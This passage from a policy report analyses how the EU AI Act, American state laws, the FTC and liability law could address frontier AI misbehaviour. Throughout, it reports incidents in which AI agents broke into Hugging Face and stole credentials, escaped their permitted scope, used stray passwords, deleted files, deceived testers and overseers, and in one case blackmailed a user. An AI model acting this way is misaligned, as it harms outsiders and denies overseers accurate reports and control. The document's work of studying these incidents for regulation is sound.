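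Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider, intentionally or negligently, broke the Act, failed to answer a request properly, refused access to the model or ignored an order. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings and challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

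| Power | What the Commission must show | Can misbehaviour alone justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to check compliance | Yes, though the Commission can ask without it |
| Own evaluation (Article 92) | The provider's information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Yes, if it points to a systemic risk |
| Order to reduce risk (Article 93) | An evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Yes, if the evaluation supports that concern |
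| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Possibly, in an extreme case |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach by the provider | No |

In the earlier example of a model that lied to its testers, a developer that assessed the problem properly and justified the release would have met its duties, so the Commission could not fine it. But if the AI Office's own tests showed the model could deceive people on a scale that threatened the EU market, the Commission could still order the developer to retrain it. The developer would risk a fine only if it ignored the order.

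This power partly makes up for the Code of Practice letting companies set their own risk levels. But the Commission cannot use it against every misbehaving model, because much misbehaviour is too small to pose a systemic risk.

### What the dates mean for the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face ended about three weeks before these powers began. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk already applied to new models, but the Commission could not yet fine companies for breaching it. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist when the conduct took place, so OpenAI would have a strong defence against a fine based only on its conduct in July. The Commission could reply that the fines had been in the Act for two years, but this shows only that OpenAI knew they were coming, since they did not yet apply in July.

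The Commission can still ask about what happened in July, because past events help show whether a provider complies now. It could also fine OpenAI for a breach that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that still ignored what the agents had done. A misleading answer to a question from the Commission would be a new breach.

Withdrawal is poorly suited to this case. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the Commission cannot take off the market. It could restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the others, but customers would lose a model that may behave well in the commercial product. An order to contain tests better would address the cause more directly, if the Act covers such tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say that the incidents could count as a failure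 of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. She published it over the weekend, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

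Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the fullest account of what the Commission asked. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

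The Commission did not name the companies that received its safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she described the recipients more broadly as all the main AI companies and said all had replied.

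Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies must answer by law, but the Commission can fine them for not answering only after a second request. The first round was therefore a fairly mild use of the powers. As Virkkunen described them, the safety questions covered companies' precautions but not how often their models act without permission.

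### What has followed

The Commission then took a firmer tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Punto Informatico reports that she told the panel about incidents involving agents from Google DeepMind and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

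Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about specific incidents on 6 November. Bloomberg dates the questions to October, but her account is more direct. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) and Diário de Notícias report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions focus much more on the models' conduct than the August questions did.

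KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the replies arrived on 24 November, a date no other outlet appears to have reported. In early December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Several outlets had already written of an "investigation" in October, but the Commission said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

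### Who can alert the AI Office?

Regulators also need to hear about misbehaviour from people other than the developer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels, each open to different people:

- A complaints tool lets anyone report a suspected breach by the provider or deployer of an AI system under the AI Office's authority. Complainants have to identify themselves, and the tool excludes breaches of the duties in Articles 53 to 55.
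- A whistleblower tool lets people with a professional connection to a provider report anonymously, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.
- A channel under Article 89(2) lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain that its developer has broken those duties.

Suppose a model's tendency to use stray passwords causes an accountancy practice to lose its files. The firm that built the practice's office assistant can complain about the model's developer through the third channel, but the practice cannot. Neither can a victim like Hugging Face, unless it also builds a system on the developer's model. Other victims have no formal way to complain about the model, though anyone can write to the AI Office informally.

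The whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three for misbehaviour inside a company. An engineer who saw an alert like the one on 27 June could report it without waiting for anyone to be harmed. EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but this is of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco, who would depend mainly on California's law if her employer identified her.

### How many people are there to investigate?

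The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New Indian Express puts the whole office at around 125.

The AI Office can also draw on the scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports. The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, which gives it grounds to evaluate a model.

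Forty people are enough to question a few companies and read the answers, but checking those answers is harder. Even METR had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts from a single incident. If the AI Office opened formal cases against two developers while receiving incident reports and safety frameworks from more than twenty, it would have to choose which claims to verify.

### Penalties in the American states

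The three state laws leave it to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to seek penalties. California's attorney general can already ask a court for up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited misleading statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. From 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's attorney general will have another source of evidence once the annual audits begin in 2028.

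California's penalties are small compared with the EU's. For a developer with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine under Article 101 would be €600 million. A Californian court could count several failures as separate violations, but the total would be comparable only if there were hundreds of them. A company may worry more about the damage to its reputation than about the money.

As in the EU, misbehaviour alone does not justify a penalty in any of the three states. Their laws also have no equivalent of Article 93, so an attorney general could not use them to make a developer add safeguards.

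### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

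The FTC does not enforce an AI safety law. Its main tool is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer might have deceived customers if it told them its agents could not leave their permitted environment when it knew they had done so. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The theft of users' log-in credentials from Hugging Face fits that test better than the damage to the platform itself, because those users could not protect themselves.

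The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 of the FTC Act. It can, however, obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years and requires regular outside assessments. Breaching the order can lead to large penalties. An order against one developer could therefore produce something close to the supervision that Congress has not enacted, but only after the FTC had proved a case about harm to consumers or the company had agreed to settle one.

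### What civil liability adds

Fines go to the state, so a victim who wants compensation has to sue. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

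Victims in the EU must rely on national negligence and contract law, and on a revised Product Liability Directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove the maker was careless, and courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove the defect, a court can presume that the product was defective.

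If an AI agent on someone's home computer deleted her family photographs without being asked, she could claim for the lost data under the directive. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not help the accountancy practice that lost 312 messages, or Hugging Face. It also does not cover a research model that its developer never placed on the market.

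Hugging Face would have to argue that OpenAI was negligent, which requires proof of what OpenAI's staff knew and did. The published reports on the alerts of 27 June and 4 July would be useful evidence. But courts in many places are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, which may include the cost of investigating a break-in. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a lawsuit connected with the Hugging Face attack, so courts may soon have to consider some of these questions.

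A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove their case.

Lawsuits can compensate victims and uncover documents, but they take years. They also do little about misbehaviour that has not yet caused a loss, such as a model that lies to its testers, which the Commission is better placed to deal with.

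### Early enforcement or dialogue?

In November 2026, three campaign and research groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament joined their open letter, summarised in Uuk's newsletter. They ask the Commission to follow up its requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also ask for the capacity to verify developers' claims about their compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. In EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), 52 experts and organisations had similarly demanded proper enforcement when the Commission was considering delays.

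The case for dialogue is partly practical. Both companies told the Commission about their July incidents before the public learned of them, according to officials quoted by Foo (2026). Companies that expect a fine for every admission may consult their lawyers first and share less. Mätzler describes the approach before August as very cooperative, and the law encourages cooperation by allowing the AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before using its powers under Articles 91, 92 or 93.

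Europe also depends on American companies for access to their most capable models. KFGO reported that in May OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. In June, Anthropic cut access to two powerful models to comply with an American national security order. Virkkunen responded that Europe was "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission still relied on negotiated access when it presented its plan for AI and cybersecurity in July, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A threat to remove a model from the European market is less persuasive if Washington may cut off access first. Removing a model would also take it away from European companies that use it to find flaws in their own software.

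President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. The Commission has shown it will take that risk. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over the company's Grok tool under another law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

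The events of the autumn weaken the argument for relying on dialogue alone. By November, after months of contact with both companies, Virkkunen said that the Commission still had no complete picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A formal question with a deadline gives a company a reason to look for facts that it does not yet have and so cannot share in friendly talks.

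The case for starting with questions and evaluations is stronger than the case for starting with fines. An evaluation requires no proof of a breach, and it would give the Commission its own results. A large fine over the events of July would probably lead to years of litigation over whether the Act covers testing and whether the power to fine took effect in time. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security, also expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

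If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to take measures against a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly promised to host embedded evaluators. If they made the same promise to the Commission, the binding terms could specify how much the evaluators may see and whom they may warn, and a company that later shut them out would probably face a fine.

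## Should law target the use, the model or the company?

Rules on use work best against a biased hiring tool, and criminal law works best against someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud. Rules on the company work better than either when an agent attacks an outsider during the developer's own testing. Rules on the model are most useful for tendencies that appear in every product built on it. A legal ban on models deceiving their overseers or exceeding their authority would address model conduct more directly, but only a narrow version looks enforceable.

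### The case for regulating use

Whether an AI output is dangerous often depends on information the model doesn't have. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used phishing to illustrate this in their newsletter essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harmful part is the linked web page, which the fraudster doesn't have to show the model. A model that refused to write such emails would also refuse to write ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

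The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and so has a stake in the outcome, makes a legal version of the argument. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, published by the firm, calls regulating development "a bank shot", an indirect way to hit the target. The guide argues that prosecuting fraudsters is a more direct way to stop fraud than making every toolmaker assess how a fraudster might use its product. It also argues that audits and assessments burden start-ups more than large rivals, and that liability for what strangers do with a model discourages open release, because a developer that publishes its model cannot control who uses it. The firm would presume that users are liable for the outputs they ask for, unless the developer is clearly at fault.

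Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, considers regulation of AI applications within a country broadly feasible and already under way, but thinks rules on frontier development are much harder to verify. The White House partly agrees. Its policy framework, quoted in Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, would create no new federal rulemaking body and leave particular applications to existing regulators. But the Cato Institute reads the same framework as giving the federal government the lead on AI development, so it isn't purely use-based.

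European critics start from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technique or business structure over another. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that the Act's compute thresholds break this principle. A developer can use a large model to train a much smaller one, which may inherit the large model's risks while staying below the threshold. The paper also notes that an agent's deployer sets its goals and limits, and is therefore well placed to choose safeguards. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the paper presents its views as the authors' own.

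The argument about context is much weaker for misbehaviour than for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the relevant facts, since their instructions ruled out the attack. Even a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test models directly for national security capabilities, including "the ability to evade human control", which a model or system has or lacks regardless of how it is used.

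### The case for regulating the model

A model that tends to use passwords it comes across may do so whether it works for an accountancy practice, a retailer or a hospital. If 5,000 accountancy practices each tested their office assistant on 1,000 jobs, they would pay for five million test runs to learn roughly what the developer could learn from one set of tests, and they would still be unable to retrain the model.

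Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a similar point in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, although they don't favour rules on models. They argue that a tendency to deceive develops during training, so users can rarely detect or correct it. Users may also be the victims, and a rule on use makes little sense when a model blackmails the person using it.

Model rules have practical advantages too. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* says that, for a given type of model, training compute tracks capability closely and is fairly easy to measure and verify. A high compute threshold also exempts small developers automatically. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators had advance notice while larger training runs were the main source of progress, because they could see which companies were gathering chips and energy and could roughly predict how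 capable the next model would be.

Training compute has since become a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly used less training compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047. Reasoning models also improve when they have more time to work on a question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Training compute is also hard to count, because a regulator has to decide whether to include failed training runs and the compute that another model used to write the training data.

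Some dangers arise only when models work together. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test on its own, but together they could help someone make a weapon.

Governments can also control models without a general rule. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. If so, developers must get individual models approved without knowing what conduct would earn approval.

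Model-level measures can still be useful. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it. Training a model not to use other people's passwords is a model-level measure, but a practice still needs to restrict which ledgers the model can open.

### The case for regulating the company

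Ball and Ramakrishnan want frontier AI law to regulate large developers as organisations. They compare AI companies with banks, which supervisors watch continuously because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. American drug law instead focuses on individual products, which rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking because models and the systems around them keep changing.

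Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. This test would include a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which the state laws' revenue test would miss. It would also cover work on a model that nobody outside the company can use.

A law that targets the company would avoid the AI Act's problem of deciding whether a research prototype came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale. It could require a covered developer to disclose at regular intervals any dangerous new tendencies in the models it trains, stores or deploys. The developer would also have to disclose major decisions between these regular reports, whatever it called the resulting model. The law could also cover failures unrelated to any particular model, such as careless vetting of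 employees or poor protection of a secret training method.

A developer might try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to look behind such arrangements. American banking rules, for example, have tests for companies under common control. Evasion would also be fairly obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

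A law for the largest companies would miss much of the risk if dangerous abilities spread widely among smaller developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same concern about California's and New York's laws. They credit both states with avoiding some of the AI Act's classification problems by focusing on the developer, but warn that a smaller company can build or deploy a highly capable agent.

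Choosing the company as the target also leaves open what the company must do, so a law could cover the right companies and still let them write their own rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention possibilities from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face, but recommend none. ARI points out that no existing American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments.

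One possible remedy is a self-regulatory organisation like those in American finance. The US executive branch was considering one in mid-2026, according to Lawfare. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, and a government agency would supervise it. The main worry is that the industry would control it.

### Three test cases

Suppose a small software firm sells a hiring tool that marks down applicants with career gaps, which disadvantages many mothers. The model behind the tool may be harmless when used to draft letters. Discrimination law can hold the employer responsible whatever tool it used, and the software firm will have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The model's developer can reduce general bias but can't check every employer's criteria. A law that applied only to companies above a $1 billion spending threshold would not cover the software firm.

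The burden of use rules depends on how broadly lawmakers define the use. HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on access to a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that it might have covered a company that advertised a vacancy on social media or drafted the job description with a chatbot. Limiting the duty to tools that rank or reject applicants would remove most of that burden.

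Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for 500 persuasive emails to bank employees. The fraud is already illegal and the criminal is the person to punish, but he may live abroad or never be caught. The company that hosts the chatbot can see all 500 requests together, which makes the fraud easier to recognise than it would be from a single email. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on the model to prevent misuse. They would instead require anyone who hosts one, such as this company, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, and it doesn't work if the criminal runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

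A court could go further and make the developer pay, since the developer can change the model and users cannot. This follows the least-cost-avoider principle, which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. a16z accepts that the argument is intuitively appealing but replies that a developer would protect itself by making the model refuse broad categories of harmless requests. That is a good reply for the phishing emails, because the model can't distinguish them from marketing.

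The third case, the attack on Hugging Face, involved no customer. OpenAI ran the agents and had also built most of what they ran on. Under a16z's presumption, a court might treat OpenAI as the user and hold it responsible. But OpenAI had not asked for the attack, so Hugging Face would probably still have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Rules on the model could require OpenAI to measure how often its agents leave their permitted scope, but they would not necessarily cover the weak sandbox or the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. Rules on the company could cover all three, whether or not OpenAI ever meant to release the research model.

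A spending threshold for developers would miss outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute, whose test agents deceived strangers, and the laboratory whose test of Gemini ended in break-ins.

| Case | Rules on use | Rules on the model | Rules on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Good fit, but broad definitions burden ordinary employers | Can reduce general bias, but not an employer's unfair criteria | Miss small software firms |
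| Criminal with a chatbot | Punish the right person, if the police can find him | Block harmless requests along with harmful ones | Can require monitoring, at a cost in privacy |
| Agent that attacks an outsider during a test | Fit poorly, because nobody chose the harmful use | Address the tendency, but not the weak sandbox | Good fit for large developers, but miss outside testers |

Lawmakers can choose different targets for different rules. The AI Act combines rules on use with rules on models, and the American state laws use a model's training compute to decide which companies they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan call that kind of combination a sensible intermediate step.

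### A direct duty not to deceive or overstep

All three approaches mostly regulate what people do before a model misbehaves. Lawmakers could instead prohibit the misbehavior itself, so that a company that develops or runs an AI model would break the law if the model deceived the people overseeing it or exceeded its authority. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for law-following AI would place legal duties on AI agents themselves, but this rule would place the duty on the company, which can pay damages and change the model.

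Such a law would cover both the office assistant that opens a locked ledger and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would not depend on intended purpose or training compute. A developer could no longer defend itself by saying it had followed its own framework.

### Proving that a model deceived someone

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can define dangerous properties such as deception clearly enough to decide when a law applies. Researchers disagree about how to measure these properties and about whether laboratory experiments predict ordinary behaviour. The properties may also emerge during training, when it is hardest to establish that a model has them. If developers came under regulation only when they found deception, they would have a reason not to look for it.

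Their objection concerns the test for which companies a law covers. If coverage depends on spending, a duty about deception can apply to companies that are already covered, and a developer can't escape regulation by failing to test, though it could still avoid a penalty that way. a16z suggests protecting developers from liability for what they promptly report to an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. That would make testing less risky, provided the protection did not also stop victims from claiming compensation. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept in a note that a trigger might be reasonable for a model that clearly shows highly dangerous tendencies.

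Unauthorised access is easier to prove than deception because it leaves evidence outside the company, as it did at Hugging Face. When a model gives a tester a false report, the only evidence may be a mismatch between the report and the model's log, and the developer usually holds both.

### Does the model have to intend it?

In ordinary speech, deception implies intent, and much criminal law requires a guilty state of mind. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that an AI agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the inner states that the same behaviour would indicate in a person. They take no position on whether machines are conscious, but their argument would be a problem for any court that had to decide what a model "meant".

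A law could avoid that question by defining deception as a pattern of behavior. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 jobs in which admitting that it skipped a safety check lowers its score, and it falsely reports doing the check in 30 of them. In 1,000 otherwise identical jobs where the admission doesn't affect its score, it does so once. Random error is unlikely to explain the difference, so the regulator can act without deciding anything about the model's mind. The intentions of the company's staff would still matter, because a court could impose a larger penalty if staff had seen the 30 false reports and released the model unchanged.

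The definition also needs limits. Meyers and colleagues describe an agent that could get its user a better deal by lying in a negotiation, and ask how a regulator would decide when lying is acceptable. A duty that protects only overseers from deception avoids most of that problem. It would still need an exception for researchers who train a model to deceive in order to study it.

"Authority" is harder to define when several companies are involved. A software firm might allow its assistant to delete messages while the accountancy practice forbids it. The law could make the narrower permission binding, but the model's developer may not know what either company decided. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands, in which nobody has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. The makers of the tools that agents use often fall outside the AI Act's main categories.

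### Why rules about a single model can miss the harm

Gardhouse and colleagues also warn against building rules around a single model or system. An agent's conduct depends on its tools, its permissions and the other agents it interacts with, all of which can change after the developer tests the model. A ban written around a single model's conduct could therefore repeat the AI Act's mistake.

The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face divided the work, so asking whether each one had exceeded its authority would take years and overlook what they did together. The duty should apply to the combined conduct of all the agents a company runs. This would not cover harm that two companies' agents jointly cause. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest handling those cases by pooling information in the AI Office or another central body, and by making more use of existing contract, tort and financial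 law.

### Should a company pay for rare events it tried to prevent?

Even a careful developer can't eliminate model misbehaviour. OpenAI found serious cases when it replayed real tasks. If each such case were an offence, every large developer would break the law daily, and regulators would in effect choose which ones to punish.

The EU's new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent offers a better formula for penalties. It applies when such results are foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Under a similar rule for agents, a company would be fined for ignoring repeated break-ins by its agent, but not for a single unexplained one.

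Compensation is a separate question, because someone has to bear the loss even if nobody was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays without proof of fault. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in ten million causes an outsider a loss, averaging €200,000. That is about 36 incidents and €7.3 million in losses a year. If a monitoring tool costs €2 million a year and halves the incident rate, a company that has to pay for the losses will buy it. If victims have to prove carelessness, the company may wait to see whether a court considers it careless to go without the tool.

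a16z opposes making developers liable when they took reasonable care and their product has no defect. It expects them to remove useful features, and fears that only companies with deep pockets would survive the lawsuits. It prefers a test from American product law that requires the victim to show that a safer and affordable design existed. Hugging Face might be able to show that, for example by pointing to stronger containment, but probably only with OpenAI's internal records.

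The objection is strongest where a user asked for the harmful output or the developer can't control how others run its model. It is much weaker where a company runs its own agents and they break into the systems of a stranger, who had no chance to refuse the risk or negotiate a contract. Strict liability limited to those cases would have almost no effect on the open release of models.

Strict liability works badly for the largest disasters. A company with €500 million in assets has little more reason to prevent a €50 billion loss than a €500 million one, since either would bankrupt it. The caps on damages that a16z proposes would reduce the incentive further. For disasters on that scale, regulators need to be able to check safeguards and stop a test before harm occurs.

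The two halves of the duty therefore call for different treatment. If agents access outsiders' systems without authorisation, the law could make the company running them liable for compensation regardless of fault, but for a fine only if its safeguards were inadequate. If a model gives false reports to the company's own testers, the law could require the company to disclose the pattern and correct it before giving the model more access. A start-up whose agent broke into a bank's systems would owe the same compensation as OpenAI would and might be unable to pay, so lawmakers would probably also have to require insurance from anyone who runs agents on a large scale.
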